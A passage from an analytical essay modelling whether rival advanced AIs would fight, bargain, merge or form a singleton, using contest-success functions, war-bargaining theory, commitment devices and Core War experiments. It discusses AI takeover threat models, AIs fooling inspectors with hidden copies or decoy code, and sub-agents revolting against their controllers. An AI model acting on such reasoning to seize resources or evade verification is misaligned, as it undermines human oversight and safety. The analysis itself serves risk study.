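| Force | Share if m = 0.5 | Share if m = 1 | Share if m = 2 |
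|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.5% | 50% | 65.8% |
| 30 | 32.2% | 30% | 23.7% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 20% | 10.5% |

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that success can mean either the probability of victory or the proportion of the prize won. If two AIs have forces of 60 and 40 and the decisiveness is 0.5, the stronger AI's success is 0.55. If 0.55 is its share of the machines, both AIs survive and meet again on nearly equal terms. If 0.55 is its chance of taking everything, one contest produces a singleton, and the low decisiveness only makes it hard to predict which AI will win.

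Whether the stronger AI's odds represent its likely share of the sites or its chance of taking them all depends on how closely the outcomes at different sites are linked. Suppose it has a 0.6 chance of winning each of 100 data centres. If the outcomes are independent, it will usually win between 50 and 70. If every centre runs the same software and one flaw opens them all, it has a 0.6 chance of winning all 100 and otherwise wins none. Estimators confuse the two meanings if they count low decisiveness as protection for the weaker AI while also assuming that every contest ends with one side destroyed.

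### Carrying an advantage from round to round

If two AIs divide the prize in each round, and each AI's winnings become its force in the next, then every round raises the ratio of their forces to the power m, the decisiveness of the contest. For example, AIs that start with forces of 60 and 40 have a ratio of 1.5, which becomes 1.5^m after one round.

| After round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
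| 1 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 25.6 |

After three rounds, the stronger AI has 51 per cent of the total if m is 0.5 and 96 per cent if m is 2. These figures illustrate how advantages build up or fade. They are not a forecast, and they depend on each of the assumptions.

The model assumes that the AIs fight over everything they have in every round. If only a tenth of their resources is at stake each time, the stronger AI with m = 2 needs 24 rounds instead of three to pass 90 per cent of the combined resources. It still keeps gaining, so limiting what the AIs can lose in one contest delays the weaker one's defeat but doesn't by itself prevent it.

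The iteration also leaves out what happens between contests. A weaker AI might use this time to copy the leader's methods and catch up. If catching up reduces the ratio to its square root before each new contest, it exactly cancels the effect of a decisiveness of 2, and the ratio returns to 1.5 every time. The weaker AI has more time to catch up when contests are less frequent, but it can also fall further behind if the leader grows faster between them.

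With more than two AIs, much depends on whether the weaker ones act together. At m = 2, the AIs that start with forces of 50, 30 and 20 hold 87, 11 and 2 per cent after two rounds. If the two weaker ones had pooled their forces from the start and stayed together, they would have matched the leader, and neither side would have gained anything.

### Producing and fighting

An AI that puts all its machines into fighting produces nothing, so it has to choose how to divide them between fighting and production. Hirshleifer (1995) studied this choice in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, which defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A book version of the paper gives examples including international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. A multipolar world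 of AIs without a common enforcer would be another example.

Anarchy in this sense differs from chaos and can last. Hirshleifer found that it lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, meaning that decisiveness is low enough, and each contestant's income exceeds what it needs to survive.

A small model shows where such conditions come from. Two AIs divide 100 machines between them. Each uses some fraction of its machines for fighting, f₁ for the first AI and f₂ for the second, and the rest for production. Let x be the number of machines the first AI holds for each one the second holds. The division is steady when fighting gives each AI the machines it already has:

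x = (x × f₁ / f₂)^m, which gives x = (f₁ / f₂)^(m/(1−m))

If m is 0.5, the exponent on the right is 1, so an AI that commits a 10 per cent larger fraction to fighting ends up with 10 per cent more machines than its rival. If m is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the AI ends up with 46 per cent more. If m is 0.9, it ends up with more than twice as many. As m approaches 1, even a tiny difference in effort lets one AI take nearly everything, and when m is 1 or more, no division is stable unless the two AIs are perfectly balanced.

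High decisiveness also lowers each AI's output during peace. If each of two AIs chooses the fraction that maximises its own output given the other's choice, both choose m/(2−m). With N equal AIs, and one unit of output from each machine used for production, each AI produces 100 × (1−m)/(N−m). The last column of the table shows how many AIs can survive if each needs 10 units.

| Decisiveness | Fraction each of two AIs uses for fighting | Output of each of the two | Most AIs that can survive |
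|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 42.9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 16.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 | 1 |

If each AI needs at least 10 units, two AIs can't both survive once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 0.89, even though the division of machines would be stable up to 1. If each needs only 1 unit, both can survive until m reaches about 0.99. The estimator therefore has to put a number on this minimum as well as on m. For an AI, the minimum might be the electricity and repairs that keep its defences running.

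### Groups, and rivals of unequal size

The small model treats each AI as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, points out that Hirshleifer did the same, and that in Hirshleifer's model the mixture of fighting and production breaks down abruptly when decisiveness passes a certain value above one or when incomes are too low. When Hausken instead treated each contestant as a group whose members can free ride on one another, the mixture remained stable even with decisiveness above one and strict income requirements.

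This makes a multipolar world of AIs less likely to last. People in countries and companies shirk, which limits how hard those groups fight. A hierarchical AI whose copies all serve the same goals has much less of this problem, so it is closer to Hirshleifer's unitary actor. Several human groups might therefore coexist at a level of decisiveness where several AIs would not. An estimate that takes its threshold from wars between human groups will probably overstate the chance of avoiding a singleton.

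In Hausken's model, even a balance between groups becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. It is also easier to upset when fighting takes more resources, when the groups differ in fighting efficiency, or when they are equal in size. Fewer groups can coexist as decisiveness rises. More can coexist when fighting takes more resources, even though their balance is then easier to upset.

A weaker contestant also has an advantage that the iteration left out. UCLA Economics' tribute page, *Jack Hirshleifer*, quotes his finding that the poorer side generally has reason to invest more heavily in fighting, so conflict can make incomes more equal. The richer side has more productive uses for its resources, so it loses more by diverting them to fighting.

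For example, one AI might have 70 machines and another 30. Each decides how many machines to use for fighting, each remaining machine produces one unit of output, and the AIs then fight over the total output with m = 1. Each AI does best by using 25 machines for fighting, which is 83 per cent of the weaker AI's machines but only 36 per cent of the stronger one's. Total output falls from 100 units to 50, and each AI takes 25. Compared with peace, the stronger AI loses 45 units and the weaker one loses 5.

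With m = 2 the weaker AI does worse. It would like to match its rival's 33 machines but has only 30. The stronger AI ends up with about 20 units and the weaker one with 17, for a total of only 37. The estimator should therefore not assume that an AI's force equals its wealth in every round. A rich AI may be holding resources back for production, and a poor one may already have committed nearly everything.

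### What replaces a broken balance

Anarchy can break down without producing a singleton. Hirshleifer allowed for two results, hierarchy and what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory because resources are consumed on the move. His example is the open sea, where fish don't defend territories because their food doesn't stay in one place. AIs might end up in a similar state if no computer were secure enough to hold for long and each AI kept moving between them. No AI would then control the rest, although all of them would be unsafe.

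Hierarchy can arise by consent as well as by conquest. Baker, Bulte and Weisdorf (2006), in *The Origins of Governments*, modelled a society in which people choose between producing and raiding. A parameter θ measures how easily raiders can steal. With no ruler, the number of raiders per producer settles at θ/(1−2θ), which is 0.75 when θ is 0.3 and 4.5 when θ is 0.45. If land isn't scarce, income is 1−2θ times its level without theft, or 40% and 10% of that level for the same two values of θ.

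A ruler can organise enough defence to make raiding unattractive, but keeps part of what people produce. In the same case without scarce land, people's income under the ruler is between 0.2 and 0.25 at both levels of θ. They are better off without a ruler when θ is 0.3 and with one when it is 0.45, and the switch comes at about 0.38. Easier theft therefore makes a sole ruler more attractive to the agents who would have to obey it. The ruler in this model sets taxes to maximise its own revenue, and people choose only between being taxed and being raided. The model also assumes that people are free to choose, which might not be true if the ruler were a powerful AI.

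The hierarchy that forms may also cover only part of the world. Konrad and Skaperdas, two economists who modelled the market for protection, found that the usual outcome is several competing lords. Fighting among the lords uses up everything that collective protection saves, and people can end up worse off than without a state. Tribes and nations likewise formed governments inside their borders but stayed in anarchy towards each other. If five large AIs each absorbed a hundred small ones, the result would be five hierarchies and no singleton.

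An estimator should therefore divide the probability that the balance breaks down among the possible outcomes. To take invented numbers, if the probability of breakdown is 0.6, and a breakdown leads to one hierarchy 50 per cent of the time, several hierarchies 30 per cent of the time and amorphy 20 per cent of the time, the probability of a singleton is 0.3. Using 0.6 as the probability of a singleton would assume that every breakdown ends with a single winner.

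### How decisive contests between AIs would be

Nobody has measured decisiveness for advanced AIs, but some features of a conflict would clearly raise or lower it. Shared software and the ability to put captured machines to work at once raise it. Independent systems, offline backups and hardware that stops working on capture lower it. Decisiveness is also lower if the last tenth of an AI's machines is much harder to take than the first, perhaps because those machines are at its best-protected sites.

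Hirshleifer thought peace was more likely when decisiveness is low, the stakes are small or technology favours defence. Surprisingly, he found that peace doesn't become systematically more likely when the two sides are more useful to each other in production, according to UCLA Economics. Trade between AIs raises what they lose by fighting, but it also increases the output they might fight over.

One could estimate the decisiveness, m, from trials. If the side with r times the force wins with odds of w to 1, the ratio form implies m = ln(w)/ln(r). If an AI with twice its opponent's computing power wins 80 per cent of mock attacks, the odds are 4 to 1 and m is 2. If it wins two-thirds of them, m is 1. The trials should also record how many machines change hands, because the odds of winning don't show whether the losers survive.

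This method needs a lot of data when the decisiveness, m, is near the threshold of 1. With a force ratio of 1.5, the stronger side wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.9 and 61 per cent if m is 1.1, so telling the two apart reliably takes thousands of trials. Yet after 20 rounds of the iteration, the ratio would be about 1.05 in the first case and 15 in the second. Estimators should usually put some probability on both sides of 1, and should say so if their answer changes completely when m moves from 0.9 to 1.1.

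The ratio form may be wrong altogether. Hirshleifer's difference form, which replaces the ratio of forces with the gap between them, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

share of AI 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (F₁ − F₂)))

The constant k sets how much each unit of difference matters. With k = 0.1, an AI with no forces still keeps 27 per cent against an opponent with 10 units, whereas under the ratio form it keeps nothing. Against an opponent with 100 units, an AI with 1 unit keeps 1 per cent under the ratio form with m = 1, but only about 0.005 per cent under the difference form. A small AI may therefore be in little danger from slightly larger rivals but have almost no chance against a much larger one. If both sides' forces grow by the same factor, the gap between them widens and the weaker side keeps less under the difference form.

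### Programs that compete for memory

Simulations can show how repeated contests turn out when nobody has chosen the value of m in advance. In Tierra, an early experiment in artificial life, self-replicating programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. Parasites evolved, according to *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026). A parasite that eliminated all its hosts would lose what it lives on, so in this sort of competition the more successful program benefits from the other's survival, though no program in Tierra could plan for it. *Computational Life* (2024) showed that self-replicating programs can arise spontaneously in a very minimal programming language. These experiments concern how replicators arise and coexist, and their programs couldn't make agreements or foresee an attack.

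Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs, called warriors, that run together in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, and it is eliminated when it executes an instruction that stops it. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter such stopping instructions through memory, others copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

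The researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors, and kept the versions that did best. At each moment, the warriors still alive shared the points, so a warrior gained by surviving and by eliminating others. In a two-sided battle, a warrior that killed its opponent halfway through would get 1.5 points and the opponent 0.5.

They began by evolving warriors separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 283 of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or drew, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 28 per cent of the 294 on average. A program evolved to beat one opponent can still lose to most others, so one AI's success against a particular rival is weak evidence of how it would do against the rest.

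In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to beat earlier ones. Over 96 runs from different starting warriors, the new warriors became steadily better against human-written opponents they had not met. Their behaviour also became more similar across runs, though their code did not. This convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs. According to their fitted curves, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

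The experiment also produced circles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A contest success function with one number for each side's force can't produce this, because if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Such circles could allow several AIs to survive, since whichever one grew would meet a rival that could beat it. But training each warrior against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of circles by 77 per cent.

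Capable AIs would probably remember old opponents and prepare for all of them, so circles are not a reliable way to prevent a singleton. The growing similarity in behaviour could leave AIs evenly matched, or it could let one method of attack work against all of them. Similar behaviour doesn't have to mean shared flaws, since the warriors' code stayed varied.

Warriors that ran many threads, or parallel lines of execution, tended to do best, because an opponent had to stop every thread to kill the warrior. This is consistent with the case for keeping many independent copies of an AI, though the threads all ran in one small memory, whereas copies of an AI could run in separate buildings.

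No lasting winner emerged, but the design made one unlikely. Each battle started afresh, so a winner kept none of the memory it had captured. Earlier champions never changed after losing, and each run evolved a single lineage rather than many populations at once. The warriors could not trade, form coalitions or improve themselves, and the language model that wrote them did not take part in the fights. The experiment is good evidence that remembering more opponents produces broader strategies, but it provides no evidence about whether an advantage in resources accumulates, which the choice of m is supposed to capture.

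Simulated societies of language models come closer to that question, because their agents can bargain as well as fight. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), the agents came to accept one sovereign. This result does not justify a high probability of conquest. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about why people submit to governments, so the agents may be repeating those ideas rather than discovering what benefits them. Among AIs, accepting a sovereign would also be closer to a merger than to conquest, and it would last only if they could rely on the terms.

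## Whether rivals merge or keep agreements instead of fighting

War between two AIs destroys resources the winner could have used. Suppose two AIs hold 100 units of resources between them, the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. The winner gets the remaining 80, so war is worth on average 0.7 × 80 = 56 units to the stronger AI and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the weaker one. If they don't fight, they can divide all 100 units, and any split that gives the stronger AI between 56 and 76 leaves both at least as well off as war would.

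These splits make up the bargaining range. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that such a range exists under broad conditions. An explanation of a war must therefore show what kept the two sides from a bargain they both preferred, as well as why one side expected to gain by fighting. The attack threshold holds the value of peace fixed, but a threatened AI can raise that value for its rival by making concessions. If each AI now holds 50 units, the stronger one would gain 6 by fighting, so a concession of 7 would remove its incentive to attack.

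Where the range falls depends on how war does its damage. In Fearon's model, each side suffers its own losses whether it wins or is defeated. If each AI lost 10 units either way, the range would run from 60 to 80. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war instead destroys part of the prize, as in the example here.

Fearon assumed that neither side likes to gamble and that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. An AI might break both assumptions, for instance if it saw no value in anything short of total control. Powell showed that a bargain exists even then. The AIs could hold a lottery that gives everything to the stronger one with probability 0.7. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, but the winner would get 100 units instead of 80. But after the draw, the loser would still have its forces, and it would rather fight with some chance of winning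 than hand over everything.

### Secrets and bluffing

If both AIs are optimistic about winning a war, the range of splits they would both accept can disappear. Suppose the stronger AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the weaker one puts its own at 0.6. They then expect 56 and 48 units from war, a total of 104, but there are only 100 units to divide. In the example, no split satisfies both once their estimates add up to more than 1.25.

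Fearon argued that rational opponents with the same information would agree about the odds, so they can disagree only if one side knows something the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each wants better terms and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Each side therefore has little reason to believe a claim that a weak opponent could make as easily as a strong one. For example, in July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

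A rational AI may risk war when it doesn't know how strong its rival is. Suppose the stronger AI sets the terms and doesn't know whether its rival has hidden weapons that would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. An offer of 40 units satisfies the rival in either case and leaves the stronger AI with 60. An offer of 24 leaves it with 76 if the rival has no hidden weapons. If the rival does have them, it rejects the offer and goes to war, and the stronger AI expects 40 units from the war. The low offer is better on average whenever the probability of hidden weapons is below 44 per cent. If that probability is 30 per cent, the stronger AI makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

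Proving an advantage to a rival can destroy the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain its plan to Russia without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that knows of a flaw in its rival's software is in the same position, because the rival can repair the flaw once it sees the proof.

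Better information doesn't guarantee peace, however. Powell cites figures showing that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's abilities and resolve quite well, so secrets can't fully explain why these wars last so long.

### Promises that will not hold

A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the stronger AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 70 to 90 per cent. War will then be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to it and 8 to its rival, and the bargaining range will run from 72 to 92. A split that gives the stronger AI 60 suits both today, but it won't last, because the stronger AI will soon expect more from war. The weaker AI can foresee that it may have to settle for as little as 8. War is worth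 24 to it now, so it may attack before its chances fall. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position need not expect an attack, because it fights out of fear of the peace it would have to accept later.

War is not certain in this case, because splits between 72 and 76 lie in both ranges. The result depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's model the rising side does, and it would leave its rival with 8. Powell analysed a version in which the declining side makes the offers. It would offer 72 and keep 28, which is better than the 24 it expects from war today. If both sides care enough about the future, war is certain in this version only when

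shift in the odds × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is less than 0.20. If the stronger AI's chance instead rose to 96 per cent, the left side would be 0.208. The two ranges would no longer overlap, and the weaker AI could keep at most 23.2 units later, so it would attack now.

The condition applies to the shift between one chance to respond and the next. A rise of 26 points in a single step makes war certain, but the same rise spread over 13 steps may not lead to war, because at each step the weaker AI loses less by conceding a little than by fighting. Rapid self-improvement can therefore lead to war even between AIs that know everything about each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's explanations, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state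 develops superintelligence.

An AI that is about to grow stronger can sometimes prevent such an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals. An AI could give its rival chips or access to its latest methods, but it would have to do so while the rival could still attack.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose attacking first adds 10 percentage points to an AI's chance of winning. War is then worth 64 to the stronger AI if it attacks first, and 32 to the weaker one if it does. Only splits that give the stronger AI between 64 and 68 keep both from attacking, and this range shrinks to zero when the advantage reaches 12.5 points. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars, since the states of 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same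 weapons. Software attacks may come closer to the extreme case. In the timing model, an attack that arrives before the defence always succeeds, and an AI that has lost everything can't punish its attacker in the next round.

Concessions can also shift the balance of power, since an AI that hands over chips has fewer with which to resist the next demand. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which the sides never fight as long as each concession changes their chances of winning only slightly. The side making demands takes as much each time as its rival will give up without a war. An AI could lose most of its power this way, and a count of wars would not show it. War is more likely over a single asset that can't be handed over in pieces, such as the only factory for advanced chips. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell's result implies that fighting is certain only if the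 concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

Peace can also waste resources. In the earlier model of producing and fighting, two equal AIs each used a third of their machines for fighting when decisiveness was 0.5. If armed peace wastes a third of the 100 units every year, and the AIs divide the rest 70 to 30, they get about 47 and 20. A war that permanently destroyed a fifth of their resources, but let the winner disarm, would be worth 56 and 24 a year, so both would prefer the war. Powell identifies this as a separate route to war, in which deterring a rival indefinitely uses more resources than removing the threat. The two AIs would do better still if they could disarm together, but that requires promises they can trust.

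### Reading each other's code

AIs might be able to inspect each other directly to check what they intend to do, which governments can't. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AIs might make their promises believable. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself.

The most ambitious idea is program equilibrium, which Leskelä traces to Tennenholtz's 2004 work. Each player submits a program that will act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose two AIs get 50 units each if both disarm and 33 each if both arm, while an AI that arms alone gets 80 and leaves its rival with 10. Without a way to commit, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. But if both submit a program that disarms when the rival's program is identical and arms otherwise,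 both disarm. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because it would then face an armed rival and get at most 33.

This exact rule is fragile, since two programs that differ by one space would treat each other as enemies. Programs could instead try to predict each other's behavior, but advanced AIs may be hard to predict. Leskelä points out that today's methods produce large systems that nobody designed piece by piece, and that such systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. AIs from different developers also lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted people to cooperate, so they might be worse than people at judging one another's honesty.

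Leskelä gives the example of a nematode worm that researchers still can't fully emulate, though it has only 302 neurons. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty of inspecting an AI, because researchers know the worm's wiring much better than the strength of its connections, while an inspector could have every weight of a neural network. The inspector could then run an exact copy of the network in thousands of test situations without understanding how it works.

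But an inspector also has to know that the code it reads is the code the AI will run. An AI could show its rival an honest program and run a different one. It could keep copies in data centres the inspector doesn't know about, or start a process before it opens itself to inspection. The larger the AI, the more places the inspector has to search. Anyone who gives a treaty the same chance of holding whether or not hidden copies are possible has probably assumed perfect inspection.

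Imperfect inspection can deter cheating if the treaty's terms are generous enough. Suppose the stronger AI gets 60 units under a treaty but could secretly build enough weapons to raise the value of war from 56 to 72. If inspectors catch it before it finishes, its rival attacks while war is still worth 56 to the stronger AI. The chance of detection must then be at least 75 per cent to deter cheating. If the treaty gives the stronger AI 66 units, a 38 per cent chance is enough.

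### Other ways to make promises believable

The AIs could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them and let it judge whether each one means to keep its promises. If all of them watched its construction, none could easily bias it. Leskelä's main concern is that the arbitrator might use more resources than the agreements save, because it would have to keep growing as the AIs did. But the AIs might need it only during an early, unstable period, after which the most important agreements would already be in place.

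Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If A can verify B because they share parts of their design, and B can verify C because of their history together, then A and C can reach an agreement through B. Longer chains are less reliable. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of five links is only 59 per cent reliable.

A simple automatic device is easier to check than a mind. Leskelä mentions the Soviet systems that were presumably built to launch a nuclear response based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. Such devices suit threats better than treaties, because a rule that triggers destruction can be simple, while a trade agreement usually can't. They also respond badly to events their designers didn't foresee.

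More elaborate methods of commitment may favour peaceful agreements. An AI that wants to make a complicated threat believable may need its victim to take part in a burdensome inspection. The victim has good reason to refuse, whereas two AIs that both want a treaty will cooperate with the inspectors.

People already use some commitment devices of this kind to coordinate software. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* discusses cryptographic systems that bind algorithmic agents even when large sums are at stake and no trusted mediator is available. It also lists weaknesses in existing mechanisms, including poor privacy and mediators who act in their own interest. These systems suit payments better than disarmament, because they can make a transfer automatically when a recorded condition is met but can't detect an AI's hidden data centre.

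Reputation is a weak guarantee that an AI will keep its agreements when the stakes keep rising. An AI that plans far ahead will behave honestly while little is at stake, whatever it means to do later. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could remove all its rivals at once, because nobody would be left to distrust it afterwards.

Leskelä suggests that early AIs might be poor at commitment even if they are better than people at most other things, and that later AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. If so, promises would be least reliable early on, when rapid growth may cause the largest shifts in power. An estimator should therefore assume a lower chance of successful agreement in the first contests than in later ones.

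### Merging goals

A merger avoids the need to trust a rival's future promises, because afterwards there is no separate rival to break them. The successor that replaces the two AIs could simply maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

U = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

Bargaining power determines the weights. Each AI will refuse a merger it expects to be worse than war, so in the running example the stronger one must get at least 56 units and the weaker one at least 24. If they divide the 20 units saved by avoiding war equally, they get 66 and 34. If the stronger AI's chance of winning later rose to 90 per cent, the same rule would give 82 and 18. The weaker AI therefore gains by merging early, and the stronger one might accept 66 to avoid being attacked while it is gaining strength.

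Weights of 0.66 and 0.34 produce shares of 66 and 34 if each AI's utility is the logarithm of the resources spent on its goals, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. But if every unit is worth the same, the successor maximises the weighted sum by spending all 100 units on the stronger AI's goals, and the weaker AI would do better by fighting. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this gap between weights and acceptable results as an open problem and suggests that slightly changing the utility functions might solve it. The AIs could also write the shares directly into the successor's goals.

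Fixed weights have another drawback. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but only if they share the same beliefs. Critch worked out what happens when they don't. The successor must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift the weights towards whichever party better predicts what the successor observes:

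new w₁ / new w₂ = (old w₁ / old w₂) × (probability party 1 gave the observation / probability party 2 gave it)

Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split. Both prefer this bet beforehand, although one of them will get nothing.

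The same rule could greatly change a merged AI. Suppose the weights start at 0.66 and 0.34, and the successor observes an event that the stronger AI had given a probability of 0.8 and the weaker AI 0.4. The stronger AI's weight rises to 0.80, and after three such observations it is 0.94. If the two probabilities had been swapped all three times, its weight would have fallen to 0.20. A merger between nearly equal AIs could therefore end up serving mostly one of them, even if neither breaks the agreement.

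*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) extends this reasoning to treaties and joint ventures. The theorem describes what an efficient agreement looks like but doesn't predict that AIs will reach one. It assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that they may have reason to lie about their beliefs, or about how well they would do without a deal.

The handover is itself a commitment problem. An AI that gives the successor its machines before its rival does the same may be unable to defend itself if the rival changes its mind. The two could take turns handing over a few machines at a time, so that no single transfer shifts the odds enough to make betrayal worthwhile, or they could move to new machines that both have inspected. Whether the merged agent later splits depends on how well its parts keep the same goals.

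In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, rival AIs negotiate a common successor instead of fighting. The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it shows what its writers found plausible and is not evidence that AIs would merge. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional variant in which the leading company has two rivals only a month behind. A reader's comment on it describes a superintelligence called Consensus-1 that rules the Earth and enforces a treaty. The treaty limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another to 50 per cent, and a robotic police force deals with violations.

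### Treaties that create a singleton

If no AI could leave the Consensus-1 treaty and survive, the treaty has created a singleton, so an estimator can't count every peaceful agreement as avoiding one. Bostrom discusses this route to a singleton in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls it unification by treaty.

Leskelä doesn't count a world as meaningfully multipolar if a central power can punish defectors. An arbitrator that only checks promises and publishes its findings leaves the world multipolar, because an AI can ignore its verdict and keep its machines. But the arbitrator could become a central power, because it needs much more computing capacity than the AIs it judges and might be able to use that capacity against them.

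Better commitment technology therefore pushes the estimate in both directions, because it makes conquest less likely but makes merging or building an enforcer more likely. Suppose that if AIs can make reliable promises, there is a 55 per cent chance that they stay separate under a treaty, a 40 per cent chance that they merge or build an enforcer, and a 5 per cent chance of conquest. If they can't, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of conquest and a 50 per cent chance that they stay separate.

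| Chance that reliable promises are possible | Conquest | Singleton by consent | Any singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

With the invented inputs used here, doubling the chance that rivals can make reliable promises cuts the probability of conquest by more than half but barely changes the probability of a singleton. Other inputs would give a different balance. An estimator who lowers the hazard of collapse into a singleton whenever war becomes less likely overlooks singletons that form by consent.

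With more than two AIs, a merger may upset the balance of power even if several powers remain. If the five rivals in the earlier coalition example merged, they would no longer free ride on one another, and together they would hold 60 per cent of the computing power. The merged AI could then become a conqueror itself, even though the coalition had protected its members from conquest.

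## Whether the parts of a dominant AI keep the same goals

An AI that has conquered, outgrown or absorbed its rivals can still lose its dominant position if its own parts develop different goals. Hoffman's claim that singletons are always stable assumes that this won't happen. Goals could diverge in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

### How parts come to disagree

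Drift is the slowest way for the parts' goals to diverge. Suppose the AI starts a copy of itself to run a chip factory. The copy must learn from its work to do the job well. What it learns changes what it thinks matters, and after some years it treats steady output as an end in itself. Another copy, running a laboratory, changes in a different direction. If nobody compares the two with the original, they end up with different goals, although neither decided to change.

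Suppose the weight a copy of the AI gives to caution, on a scale of 0 to 100, moves up or down at random by one point a year. After a century it is typically 10 points from where it began, because random steps partly cancel out. Two copies that change independently are typically 14 points apart. If the AI resets every copy to the original once a year, the typical gap never exceeds about 1.4 points. But if all the copies face the same pressure and lose half a point every year, the AI's goals can change without it splitting, since after a century the copies are 50 points from the original and still agree with each other.

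Delegation can introduce a wrong goal from the start. The top level designs a subordinate, gives it a goal and tests it. If the tests miss a misunderstanding, the subordinate passes it on to the agents it builds. In the earlier example of an AI with 8,421 running programs on four levels, if each handover of the goal succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about eight handovers go wrong. Because the errors pass downwards, about 25 programs end up with a wrong goal. Most of these are at the bottom and do one small task each. An error in one of the 20 programs just below the top is much more serious, since each directs a twentieth of the whole. The chance of at least one such error is 2 per cent. If every program took its goal directly from the top level's original, only about eight would have a wrong one.

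A self-improving AI has the same difficulty with its successors. Before handing control to a more capable version, it tries to establish that the new version shares its goals, but it may not understand that version's reasoning well enough to be sure. If each handover has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that 1,000 in a row all preserve them is 37 per cent. A successor with different goals that takes over everything at once changes the singleton's goals but doesn't split it. A split is more likely when the AI upgrades its parts at different times, because an old version that notices the new one's goals are different may refuse to give up its part.

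A part may also try to seize control for itself, and some goals make this likely from the start. If an AI wants as many machines as possible for itself, two exact copies of it are rivals, because "itself" means a different program in each. Copies that want a certain state of the world, no matter who brings it about, don't have this conflict until their goals drift. To seize control, a part that disagrees would have to gather machines and allies, and attack when it expects to win.

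The attack threshold also applies to a part deciding whether to revolt. A part whose goals are close to the top level's has little to gain by revolting, but may also have little to lose. Suppose it values running the world itself at 100, obeying at 95, and a failed revolt, after which a loyal copy replaces it, at 90. It revolts if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it valued failure at 0, the threshold would be 95 per cent. The threat of deletion does little to deter an agent that cares only about how the world turns out, because a loyal replacement would pursue nearly the same goals.

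A merged AI contains different goals from the beginning. Under Critch's rule, it gives more weight over time to whichever founder predicted events better, and in the earlier example three observations cut the weaker founder's weight from 0.34 to 0.06. If no part of that founder survives as a separate agent, no one can object. But the founder might have kept some loyal agents, with their own machines, to watch over its interests. These agents can now expect about 6 of the 100 units if they stay, whereas their founder could expect 24 from war before the merger. If they still have anything like the founder's old strength, they gain by leaving.

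### From disagreement to fragmentation

A part that disagrees can split the singleton only if it can also leave and survive, so it must control enough computers and avoid being corrected.

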